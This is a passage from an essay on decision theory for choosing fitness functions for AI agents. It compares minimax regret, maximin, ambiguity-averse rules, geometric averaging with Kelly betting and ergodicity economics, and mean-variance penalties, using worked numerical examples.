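A third objection, which Chernoff thought very serious, is that adding a losing agent can change which of the other agents minimax regret selects. Suppose agent X scores 5 and 15 in two environments, and agent Y scores 11 and 10. The best scores are 11 and 15, so X's largest regret is 6 and Y's is 5, and Y is selected. If agent Z is added, with scores of 0 and 20, the best score in the second environment rises to 20. The largest regrets are now 6 for X, 10 for Y and 11 for Z, so X is selected, although the scores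 of X and Y haven't changed.

Z does add some information, since it proves that a score of 20 is possible in the second environment, but it gives no evidence about which environment is the real one and doesn't change what anyone would get by choosing X or Y. The objection is particularly relevant to a fitness function because when engineers improve agents by selection, the candidates change in every round, and under minimax regret a candidate that never wins can determine which of the others survives.

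An obvious repair is to compare only two agents at a time, so that no third agent can interfere. Take three agents with these scores in three environments:

P: 0, 1, 3

Q: 3, 0, 1

R: 1, 3, 0

When only P and Q are compared, P's largest regret is 3 and Q's is 2, so Q wins. By the same calculation, R beats Q and P beats R. No fitness function can reproduce this cycle, because fitness functions always give transitive rankings.

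A better repair is to measure regret from a fixed benchmark, such as the best score any possible agent could get in each environment. If the designer knows from the start that 20 is possible in the second environment, X beats Y whether or not Z is a candidate. An agent's fitness then depends only on its own scores. The benchmark is easy to find for a puzzle with a known solution, but may be impossible to find for an open-ended task.

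### Milnor's axioms

Milnor set out these trade-offs systematically. In the form that his study took in 1954, it lists ten conditions that one might want a rule to satisfy. Giving every environment equal weight, maximin and minimax regret each satisfy nine of the ten, and each fails a different one:

| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: a new candidate doesn't change the order of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |
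| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every agent's score in one environment doesn't change the order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Column duplication: listing an environment twice doesn't change the order | No | Yes | Yes |

X, Y and Z show how minimax regret fails. Equal weights fail because splitting environment 1 into ten environments puts B ahead of A, as the first section showed.

To see how maximin fails, suppose that every agent gets 6 extra points in environment 1. The lowest scores become 4 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, so B replaces C as the winner. Every agent gets the same extra points, so it's hard to see why they should affect the designer's choice. The statistician Herman Rubin argued for ignoring them. Suppose there is some chance that the designer's decision will have no effect, because the score will depend on the environment alone. The designer should then choose as if the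 decision did matter, since otherwise the choice makes no difference. Anyone who accepts this for every such case must also accept column linearity.

A defender of maximin can answer that the bonus changes which environments are worth worrying about. Once environment 1 is comfortable, a cautious designer turns to environment 2, where B does better than C. This is consistent, but the designer is then responding to how bad the environments are rather than to how much difference the choice of agent makes in them.

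No rule satisfies all ten conditions. Milnor showed that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies row adjunction, column linearity and three basic conditions: the ranking is complete and transitive, it doesn't depend on how we label the agents and environments, and an agent that scores higher in every environment ranks higher. But equal weighting fails column duplication.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) concludes that all the criteria have failings. It favours equal weights because row adjunction is, in the lecturer's view, particularly important in their field. The slides also recommend a compromise by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who ranked each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest scores. In the table, Hurwicz's rule ranks A first, or C if the lowest score gets more than about 90 percent of the weight. It never ranks B first, because it ignores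 the scores in between.

Milnor's dilemma arises only for people who claim to know nothing about which environment is more likely. Someone who has real probabilities for the environments doesn't regard them as interchangeable, so they reject the condition about labels, and when they divide an environment in two, they divide its probability as well. Most people know at least something about which environments are more likely, and the next proposal is for them.

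### A set of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because preferring the first urn when red wins suggests that the probability is below one half, and preferring it when black wins suggests that it is above one half.

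Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a theory of such preferences in 1989. The chooser has a set of probability distributions, works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and ranks the options by the lowest result:

V(agent) = min over p in P [ Σ p(E) · utility in E ]

This rule is the same as expected utility when P contains one distribution, and the same as maximin when P contains every distribution. Someone who thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 percent values a bet on either colour there at 40 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent for the first urn. A similar rule in statistics, Herbert Robbins's Γ-minimax, uses Γ for the set of distributions.

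Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for expected utility. Their main change was to weaken independence, so that a preference between two gambles must hold after each is mixed with a third only if the third gives the same utility in every environment. For example, a cautious person might be indifferent between the agents that score (10, 0) and (0, 10). Mixing each equally with (0, 10) turns the first into a steady 5 and leaves the second unchanged. Full independence would require the person to remain indifferent, although only the first mixture removes the risk. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead assume that a mixture of two equally good gambles is never worse than either.

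Suppose the designer is sure only that each of the four environments in the table has a probability of at least q, and treats the scores as utilities. An agent's lowest expected score is then q times its total score, plus 1 − 4q times its lowest score, since the worst distribution gives all the spare probability to the agent's worst environment. This is maximin when q is 0 and equal weighting when q is 25 percent. C, maximin's choice, ranks first only while q is below about 6.8 percent, so even a little knowledge about the probabilities is enough to overturn maximin here. B ranks first between about 6.8 and 8.1 percent, and A ranks first above that.

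The example also shows the theory's main weakness. The axioms imply that the chooser has a set of distributions but don't determine which distributions belong in it, and a person who can't name one probability may find it no easier to say whether the lower limit is 6 percent or 9 percent. The rule is an improvement where outside evidence supports the limits, such as a count of the balls in an urn or a safety record that rules out very high failure rates.

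Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning, infra-Bayesianism, on the same rule from 2020 onwards. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees depend on one of these descriptions being true. But a learner is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't store a complete description. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. It might require every second digit in a sequence to be 0 and leave the other digits unconstrained. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

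Under any rule of this kind, the worst distribution may change after an observation, so an agent that simply updates each distribution can abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by having the agent also track the utility at stake in the courses of events that the observation has ruled out. The agent still assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, so if they are vague, it will be nearly as cautious as under maximin.

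### Behind the veil of ignorance

The best-known dispute about maximin is between the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, over how to choose a society. Suppose the rows of the table are three societies, the columns are four equally large groups of people, and each score is how well a group lives in that society. A person must choose a society without knowing which group they will belong to. In the 1950s Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, and so choose the society with the highest average utility, which is A if the scores are utilities.

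Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but his choosers behind the "veil of ignorance" don't know the probabilities either. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off group. Going by the table alone, they would choose C.

Rawls thought maximin suited this choice because of three features, though he did not think it was a good rule for uncertain choices in general. The choosers have no sound basis for estimating probabilities. They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin secures. And the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept, such as slavery or severe poverty. He added that people must be able to keep the agreement once the veil lifts, and that those who did badly in an unequal society might be unable to honour a bargain made for the sake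 of a higher average.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 with everyday cases. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job is offered a much better one in Chicago, but must fly there to take it. The worst possible outcome is death in a plane crash, so under maximin they should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. He also argued that following maximin means acting as if one were almost certain to end up in the worst position, which is an odd belief for someone who claims to have no probabilities. The least favourable weights illustrate the same point for C.

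Rawls had already answered cases like the flight by restricting his principle to the basic institutions of society. A traveller knows roughly how often planes crash, so the first of the three features is missing. Harsanyi found it strange that a moral principle should hold for large questions and fail for small ones. That isn't quite fair to Rawls, who had given reasons for treating the large question differently, but his defence does depend on those reasons.

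The second and third features support C even without maximin. Suppose a score below 5 means an unacceptable life, and gains above 5 hardly matter. If we give every acceptable life a utility of 1 and every other life a utility of 0, then with equal probabilities the expected utilities are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for C, so Harsanyi's impartial person would also choose C.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree partly because they measure different things. Rawls compares people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity, while Harsanyi compares their utilities, and he expected an extra dollar to add less utility for the rich than for the poor. If the scores in the table are incomes and utility is logarithmic in income, Harsanyi's rule selects B instead of A. Only the first of Rawls's features, the lack of probabilities, supports maximin as a rule in its own right. It does so only if complete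 ignorance is a reason to plan for the worst group rather than to treat all the groups alike.

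## The case for the geometric average

In the table, agent A has the highest expected score and agent C has the highest minimum. Agent B comes first if we multiply the scores instead of adding them. If an agent gets the scores s₁, s₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its geometric average is

G = s₁^p₁ × s₂^p₂ × s₃^p₃ × …

With four equally likely environments, this means multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root:

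A: (1 × 4 × 16 × 64)^(1/4) = 8

B: (4 × 8 × 16 × 32)^(1/4) ≈ 11.3

C: (7 × 7 × 7 × 7)^(1/4) = 7

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log G = p₁ log s₁ + p₂ log s₂ + p₃ log s₃ + …

The right-hand side is the expected logarithm of the score. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the agent with the highest geometric average also has the highest expected logarithm. In base 2, the logarithms of A's scores are 0, 2, 4 and 6, which average 3. The logarithms of B's scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.5. Raising 2 to the power of each average gives the geometric averages again, 8 for A and about 11.3 for B.

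Under the geometric average, only the ratios between scores affect the ranking. B scores four times as much as A in environment 1, twice as much in environment 2 and half as much in environment 4. The product of B's scores is therefore four times A's, so B ranks higher, even though A scores 32 points more than B in environment 4 and only 7 fewer in the first two environments combined.

The geometric average is never higher than the expected score, and equals it only when an agent scores the same in every environment. C therefore stays at 7, while B falls from 15 to 11.3 and A from 21.25 to 8. The geometric average works much like a penalty for variance, because it falls further below the expected score when an agent's scores vary more relative to their size.

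### When results multiply

The long-run argument for the expected score relies on results being added together, but many results multiply instead. An investor's profit next year depends on how much money is left after this year, and the size of a population depends on how many parents there were in the last generation.

Harwood illustrates the difference with a gambler who starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so each toss raises expected wealth by 5 percent. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90. After n tosses with H heads and T tails, the average factor per toss is

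(1.5^H × 0.6^T)^(1/n) = 1.5^(H/n) × 0.6^(T/n)

As the number of tosses grows, the shares of heads and tails both approach one half, and the average factor per toss approaches the geometric average of the two factors, √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. In the long run the gambler almost certainly loses about 5 percent per toss.

After 100 tosses, the gambler's expected wealth is about $13,150, but a run with 50 heads leaves 52 cents. More than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts. The chance of finishing with more than $100 is about 14 percent after 100 tosses and about 1 in 7,000 after 1,000.

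If very many gamblers each toss their own coin and share everything equally after each round, each gains about 5 percent per round. Harwood shows that everyone's wealth can also grow with less sharing. If the winners give half of their gains to the losers, the factors become 1.25 and 0.85. The expected factor is still 1.05, but the geometric average rises to about 1.03, so each member's wealth grows in the long run. The expected score is therefore suitable when people pool their results, but the geometric average is a better fit for one person who goes through the results in sequence.

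A gambler without partners can do something similar by risking less. If they stake only a quarter of their wealth on each toss of the same coin, each toss multiplies their wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and the geometric average of these factors is about 1.006. A run with 50 heads and 50 tails then turns $100 into about $186.

The scores in the table could also be factors that multiply an agent's resources. If chance picks a new environment in every period, B will almost certainly end up ahead of A. But if chance picks an environment once and the agent stays there, A has a one-in-four chance of being in the environment that multiplies its resources by 64 every period, so B isn't sure to win, however many periods pass. Like the long-run argument for the expected score, this argument doesn't apply to lasting uncertainty about the environment.

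### Bernoulli, Kelly and Latané

In 1738, Bernoulli applied the logarithm to the St. Petersburg gamble for a psychological reason. He supposed that the utility of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, and the logarithm is the function with that property. If we apply it to total wealth, someone with $1,000 should pay at most about $11 for a gamble that pays 2ⁿ dollars, and a millionaire at most about $21.

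*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) recounts that the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root ten years before Bernoulli proposed the logarithm, and that Bernoulli thought the two theories remarkably similar. But the two functions rank A and B in the table differently. The square roots of the scores average 3.75 for A and about 3.62 for B, so Cramer's function ranks A first, while the logarithm ranks B first. Diminishing returns to wealth are therefore a reason to use some function that flattens out, but not a reason to choose the logarithm in particular.

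A different reason for using the geometric average appeared in 1956, when John L. Kelly studied how much a gambler should stake on a series of favourable bets. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives his simplest result. If each bet doubles the stake with probability p ≥ 1/2 and otherwise loses it, the gambler's wealth grows fastest when they stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth each time.

With a 60 percent chance of winning, that fraction is 20 percent, and wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet in the long run. A gambler who stakes 40 percent slowly loses money, even though the odds favour them on every bet. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, which rises by 20 percent per bet, but leaves the gambler only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money after ten bets.

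Mathematicians later proved more about Kelly's rule. According to Harwood, the ratio between a Kelly gambler's wealth and that of someone with an essentially different strategy tends to infinity as the bets continue, even if the odds change from one bet to the next. The rule also minimises the time needed to reach a given level of wealth. (This second result holds in the limit, for distant goals.)

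The economist Henry Latané reached the same rule for investors at about the same time. He wanted a criterion that didn't depend on each investor's taste for risk, and proposed choosing the portfolio with the greatest chance of being worth more than any other after many periods. When returns compound, that is the portfolio with the highest geometric average return.

Kelly's rule is riskier to follow than its long-run properties suggest. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. Under Kelly's rule, the median gambler finished with $17,269, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 failed to make a profit, and one was left with $18. When the gamblers staked half as much, the median fell to $8,043 and only one finished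 above $100,000, but the number who failed to make a profit fell to 46. Ziemba, who has used the method for his own investments, often recommends these smaller stakes.

The rule also assumes that the gambler's probabilities are correct. Ziemba gives the example of an investment that Mohnish Pabrai, a fund manager, judged to have an 80 percent chance of at least doubling, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Kelly's rule gives a stake of 97.5 percent of one's wealth, and Pabrai invested 10 percent. If the chances of breaking even and of losing everything were really 10 percent each, the rule would give a stake of about 78 percent. Since staking too much can turn growth into loss, a gambler who is unsure of the probabilities has good reason to stake less than the rule gives.

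### Ergodicity economics

Peters, a physicist, turned Kelly's argument into a criticism of economics. He traces the expected value to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two players should divide the stakes of an unfinished game. They listed all the ways the game could have ended, in effect treating each as a parallel world, and gave each player their average winnings across them.

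Because a gambler can't collect money from parallel worlds, Peters thinks an average over them is relevant only if real people share their results, or if it happens to equal the average that one person experiences over time. Physicists call a quantity ergodic when these two averages are equal. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because its average over gamblers grows by 5 percent per toss while a single gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent per toss.

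If we calculate the growth rate over time for someone who buys a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble, we get Bernoulli's formula, with the logarithm of total wealth. Peters regards this as an improvement on Bernoulli because it derives the logarithm from the way wealth multiplies, without assuming anything about how people value money. If a gamble adds or subtracts fixed amounts instead, the change in wealth is ergodic, and someone who wants the fastest growth should maximise the expected value. Ergodicity economics, the research programme that grew out of this work, therefore predicts that the same person will take different risks depending on whether gains add up or multiply.

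The experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* supports the prediction. Participants behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and linear utility when gains and losses were added to it. Critics reply that the probabilities were harder to work out in one condition than in the other. They also argue that ordinary expected utility predicts a similar change for people who plan several bets ahead.

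The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang made a more basic objection in 2020. Expected utility theory concerns a single choice, so it doesn't assume that anyone will repeat a gamble or that averages over time equal averages over people. They added that the growth rate can be a bad guide to a single choice. Suppose someone must choose between losing 99 percent of their wealth for certain and taking a gamble that will almost certainly make them richer but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving them with nothing. The geometric average of the gamble is 0, so maximising growth means accepting the certain loss.

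Peters's argument explains why the logarithm keeps appearing where results compound, but it doesn't show that everyone should want the fastest long-run growth. Economists had already attacked that assumption in the work of Kelly and Latané.

### Samuelson's objection

The best-known critic was the economist Paul Samuelson. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he agreed that someone who maximises the geometric average will almost certainly finish a long enough series of investments with more money than someone who doesn't. But he denied that this makes the strategy best for everyone, because a person may also care about how far ahead or behind they finish in the unlikely cases.

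Samuelson later described three investors to Ziemba. They can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a stock that is equally likely to turn each dollar into $4 or into 25 cents. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1/wealth, so she minds large losses more than Dick does. Each investor divides their money between cash and stock in the same way in every period:

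| | Best share in stock | Geometric average growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | All | 0% |
| Dick | 1/2 | 25% |
| Harriet | 2/9 | About 18% |

Dick will almost certainly end up richer than both the others. But if Harriet copied him, she would value each dollar invested for one period at exactly $1, the same as cash. With her own choice of 2/9, she values it at about $1.11. Over ten periods, the two values are $1 and about $2.87. Her loss from copying Dick grows with time, even though copying him would almost certainly make her richer than her own choice would. Tom would also lose by copying Dick, because he is willing to accept a large risk of poverty for a small chance of a vast fortune.

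In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that a rival who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he didn't regard beating other investors as his goal.

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, but replies that they don't make the method less useful for people who want long-run growth. He quotes Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, who said the dispute depends on what determines an investor's utility. Maximising the logarithm of wealth becomes the best strategy in the long run if utility depends on the rate of growth achieved, but it need not even approach the best strategy if utility depends on final wealth and the function stays the same as the game gets longer. Markowitz also saw no objection to saying that one portfolio does better than another in the long run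 if it is certain to stay ahead from some point on.

That point may be a long way off. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low, but that risky ventures may need very many. Even in the simple bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, a gambler who stakes Kelly's 20 percent needs about a thousand bets to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10 percent.

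Samuelson's objection means that compounding alone doesn't justify ranking agents by the geometric average. The designer must also care about the growth rate itself, or have a utility close to the logarithm of the final result. A designer with Harriet's utility should choose a more cautious agent, and a designer with Tom's should choose a bolder one, however many periods the agent will run for.

### Bargaining, betting and exploring

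Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of essays, makes a case that depends less on the long run. Garrabrant noticed that several methods from different fields maximise a geometric average, and he thinks they share a kind of fairness. They prevent one person, or one hypothesis about the world, from getting everything.

One of these methods is Nash bargaining, the mathematician John Nash's rule for reaching agreements. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose one plan gives two people gains of 16 and 1, and another gives them 6 each. Someone with an equal chance of being either person would expect 8.5 from the first plan and 6 from the second. The geometric averages are 4 and 6, so Nash's rule selects the second plan.

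Maximin would select it too, but the two rules differ if the first plan gives gains of 16 and 3. Its geometric average is then about 6.9, so the parties choose the first plan, which Rawls's principle would exclude. Nash's rule is thus a compromise between Harsanyi's average and Rawls's concern for the worst off. It also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, because multiplying all of one person's gains by ten raises every product tenfold and leaves the order of the plans the same.

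Garrabrant interprets Kelly's rule as a bargain between hypotheses. A gambler who gives heads a probability of 60 percent can imagine giving $60 to an adviser who is sure of heads and $40 to another who is sure of tails. Each adviser bets the full amount at even odds. The gambler ends up with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails, the same as if he had followed Kelly's rule and bet 20 percent of the $100 on heads. A gambler who maximises expected wealth would instead let the first adviser bet the whole $100. Garrabrant's interpretation gives a reason to follow Kelly's rule even for a single bet, but only to someone who thinks hypotheses deserve a fair share of the money.

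A third example is Thompson sampling, a method for learning which of several options is best. The chooser picks each option with the probability that it is best. Suppose the first of two options has a 70 percent chance of being best, and a policy's score is its chance of picking the best option. Always choosing the first option gives an expected score of 0.7, while Thompson sampling gives only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But always choosing the first option scores 0 if the second is best, so its geometric average is 0. Thompson sampling has a geometric average of about 0.54, the highest possible for any policy. It also keeps trying the second option, so the chooser can discover a mistake.

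Exploration is useful only if there is time to use what one learns, and a fair deal is easier to maintain if the parties will meet again. Garrabrant acknowledges that these reasons are weaker when few decisions remain. He also considers someone who controls only a small part of a large total they want to increase, such as all the money available for a cause. The logarithm of the total is nearly a straight line over the small range this person can affect, so they should choose almost exactly as if maximising the expected total.

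Garrabrant admits that he has no complete theory and, in particular, can't say in general where the zero points should be. Bargainers have a zero point because each knows what they would get without a deal, but an agent that chooses alone may have no such baseline. Garrabrant also gives up the independence axiom, a choice that has drawbacks as well as arguments in its favour.

### Geometric averaging in ethics

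Harwood asks what would happen if people who judge actions by their consequences maximised the geometric average of whatever they value. In one of his examples, a gamble has a 51 percent chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe, now and in the future, and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Someone who maximises expected goodness must accept every time the gamble is offered, and after enough repeats there will almost certainly be nothing left. Under the geometric average, nobody should accept even once. Harwood observes that humanity can't pool its results with other Earths that took the same gamble.

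The geometric average also makes an agent less willing to gamble on tiny chances of enormous prizes. Suppose a gamble has a 1 percent chance of success, and failure halves the agent's utility. For the gamble to be worth taking, success must add more than 49.5 times the agent's present utility under the expected value, and more than about 6 × 10²⁹ times under the geometric average. If failure would reduce utility to zero, no prize is large enough under the geometric average.

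But the same caution leads to strange choices when the chance of disaster is tiny. Harwood compares a certain loss of 99.9 percent of the population with a gamble that carries a 10^(−100,000) chance of extinction and otherwise makes the population as large as anyone wants. The geometric average is higher for the certain loss. This violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of extinction is small enough to make the two options equally good. Harwood thinks this is no more absurd than accepting an almost certain loss for a minute chance of an enormous gain, as someone who maximises expected value must sometimes do.

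In his treatment of rescues, the problem is different: the plan that the geometric average favours depends on whether we count people who are in no danger. Suppose a rescuer can either save one of 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving all of them. Each person has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving under the first plan and a 1 percent chance under the second, so all of them would vote for the second. If we count only the lives saved, the geometric averages are 1 and 0, which favours the first plan. If we also count a million people who are in no danger, the averages become 1,000,001 and about 1,000,010, which favours the second.

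The ranking therefore depends on people the decision doesn't affect. Harwood imagines a starship captain who must choose between saving 540,000 people in his fleet for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000,000 and a 90 percent chance of saving 500,000. If the fleet holds the only people alive, the certain option has the higher geometric average. If another fleet of a million people has survived many light years away, the gamble has the higher average. The captain would need to find out about the other fleet before choosing, even though his choice can't affect it.

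Harwood compares this with an objection that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed. If we tried to maximise average welfare over all of history, the decision to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Harwood replies that some facts of this kind do seem relevant. A conservationist might reasonably take fewer risks with a colony of parrots if it were the last one, and the deaths of 100 people seem worse if they are the last 100 people alive. This is a good reason to value the survival of a species, but a weaker reason for the captain's choice to depend on a distant fleet, since the species survives whatever he does.

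A critic can also object that Harwood has only changed the utility function rather than proposed a new rule, since his proposal gives the same ranking as the expected logarithm whenever all values are positive. Harwood answers that how good each outcome is and how to choose between uncertain outcomes are separate questions. Two people can agree that saving ten lives is ten times as good as saving one and still choose different gambles.

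This answer works if people can measure goodness without using gambles, for example by counting lives. It doesn't work for von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which comes from a person's choices between gambles and so already includes their attitude to risk. Taking the geometric average of those utilities would count the same caution twice.

### Zeros, negative scores and the zero point

If an agent has any chance of scoring 0, its geometric average is 0. An agent that fails in one environment out of a million therefore ties with one that fails in all of them. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, a geometric average over runs would have ranked GPT-4o last or tied for last because of its worst run.

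One fix is to compare the probabilities of scoring 0 first, and use the geometric average of the other scores only to break ties. As in Harwood's extinction example, this gives absolute priority to avoiding zeros. Another fix is to add a small constant to every score, but then the constant can determine the ranking. Suppose an agent scores 0 in one environment and 100 in each of the other three. If we add 0.01 to every score, the agent's geometric average is about 10, which is higher than agent C's. If we add 0.001 instead, its average is about 5.6, which is lower than agent C's.

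The treatment of luck also affects the result, as it does under maximin. The agent in the first section that scores 0 or 20 on a coin toss still beats C if the toss counts as luck within one environment, but its geometric average is 0 if heads and tails count as separate environments.

Negative scores are a bigger problem for the geometric average than zeros. Scores of −4 and −9 have a product of 36, whose square root is 6, so two bad results average to a good one. Scores of −4 and 9 have a negative product, which has no real square root. The geometric average therefore doesn't work with many ordinary scoring schemes, such as profit and loss or a game that takes away a point for each wasted move, unless the designer first adds enough to every score to make them all positive.

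Adding a constant to every score can change the ranking by geometric average. If we add 100 to every score in the table, the geometric averages become about 118.9 for A, 114.5 for B and 107 for C, so A overtakes B. The differences between the scores are now small relative to the scores themselves, so the geometric average nearly equals the expected score. The ranking by expected score doesn't change, because every expected score rises by the same 100.

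Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes neither ranking. The geometric average has a further advantage if each environment has its own units. Suppose someone reports only the scores in environment 1 in millimetres instead of centimetres, which multiplies them by ten. The expected scores become 23.5 for A, 24 for B and 22.75 for C, so B overtakes A. Every geometric average rises by the same factor, the fourth root of ten, so the order doesn't change. This is useful for benchmarks that combine tasks with different metrics, as long as each metric has a meaningful zero.

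Money, populations and numbers of offspring have a natural zero, but utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense doesn't, since adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents. If we give the worst outcome a utility of 0, as their proof does, any agent with a chance of that outcome gets a geometric average of 0. In the table, subtracting half a point from every score puts A last, and adding eight points puts it first.

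## Penalising variance

B overtakes A under the geometric average because B's scores are more even. A designer who wants even scores can also ask for them directly, by subtracting a penalty from the expected score:

fitness = μ − λσ²

Here μ is the expected score, σ² is the variance and λ is a constant that the designer chooses. The variance is the average squared distance between an agent's scores and its expected score. B's scores lie 11, 7, 1 and 17 points away from 15, so its variance is (121 + 49 + 1 + 289) / 4 = 115. The ranking depends on λ:

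| | Expected score | Variance | Fitness, λ = 0.005 | Fitness, λ = 0.05 | Fitness, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 21.25 | 640.7 | 18.0 | −10.8 | −42.8 |
| Agent B | 15 | 115 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Agent C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A ranks first when λ is below about 0.012, B when λ is between about 0.012 and 0.070, and C when λ is higher. The designer therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular λ. The right value also depends on the units, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred, so λ must be divided by ten to keep the same ranking. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this ranking, though it can change the ranking by geometric average.

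### Markowitz's reasons

Penalising variance comes from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that investors should maximise expected return, because it never gives them a reason to diversify and he thought diversification was obviously sensible. An investor who follows the rule puts all their money into the security with the highest expected return. If several securities tie for the highest, any combination of them is as good as any other.

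Agent F, which has A's scores in reverse, shows what the expected value misses. If the scores are profits and an investor puts half their money into A and half into F, the profits are 32.5, 10, 10 and 32.5. The expected profit is still 21.25, but the variance falls from about 641 to about 127. For shares w₁ and w₂ of the money, the variance of the combination is

σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ × covariance

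The covariance is negative when one investment tends to do well while the other does badly, as with A and F. Markowitz used covariance to explain why a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less diversified than one of sixty securities from several industries. Railways tend to do badly at the same time, so their covariances are high. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that an investor could remove all risk by holding enough different securities.

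These are good reasons to care about more than the expected value, but they aren't specific to variance. Splitting the money between A and F also raises the geometric average, from 8 to about 18. Markowitz proposed working out which portfolios have the lowest variance for a given expected return and letting the investor pick one, so he didn't prescribe a value of λ. He also thought the rule suited investment better than speculation, because someone who dislikes variance will never accept a fair bet, while a speculator may like a small chance of a large gain.

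When luck and uncertainty about the environment are both present, variance has one advantage over the minimum, because the total is the same however a designer separates the two. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, divides the total variance into the average of the variances under each hypothesis about the world and the variance of the averages across hypotheses. An agent that scores 0 or 20 on a coin toss thus has a variance of 100 whether the toss counts as luck within one environment or as a difference between two. A designer who penalises only differences between environments still has to decide how to classify the toss.

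### Good surprises count as harm

Suppose agent L scores 7, 7, 7 and 64. It matches C in three environments and beats it by 57 points in the fourth, so it dominates C. But L's variance is about 609, and with λ = 0.05 its fitness is

21.25 − 0.05 × 609.2 ≈ −9.2

C's fitness is 7, so C ranks higher. This breaks the condition that an agent which is better everywhere must not rank lower. If we start with C and raise its score in environment 4, its fitness rises until that score reaches about 20 and then falls. Once the score passes about 34, the agent ranks below the original C. A smaller λ raises both of these points but doesn't remove them, because the variance grows quadratically with the score in environment 4 and the expected score grows only linearly.

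The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made this objection in a general form in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate it with two lottery tickets. One pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the other pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625, so with λ = 0.025 both have a fitness of 4.375, even though everyone should prefer the second.

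Borch showed how to build such a pair for any two combinations of mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) that someone claims to find equally good, provided that both numbers differ. Each gamble pays x with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one pays y₁ and the other pays y₂, where

x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁(σ₁ − σ₂) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

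y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

The gambles have the required means and standard deviations, and differ only in that one pays more when it wins. Borch concluded that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between two different combinations of mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. Borch's proof shows that a person can't be indifferent between every pair of gambles with those means and variances, but they may be indifferent between some pairs.

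D. P. Baron replied to Borch in 1977 that someone who maximises expected utility, and whose preferences always depend only on mean and variance, must have a quadratic utility function:

u(s) = 2as − s², with expected value 2aμ − μ² − σ²

This function peaks at a score of a and then falls. Anyone with quadratic utility who is indifferent between the two tickets must have a peak at 35, which makes 25 and 45 equally good. To fix this, Baron excluded gambles with payoffs above the peak. That rules out Borch's examples, but also the high scores that a designer may care about most.

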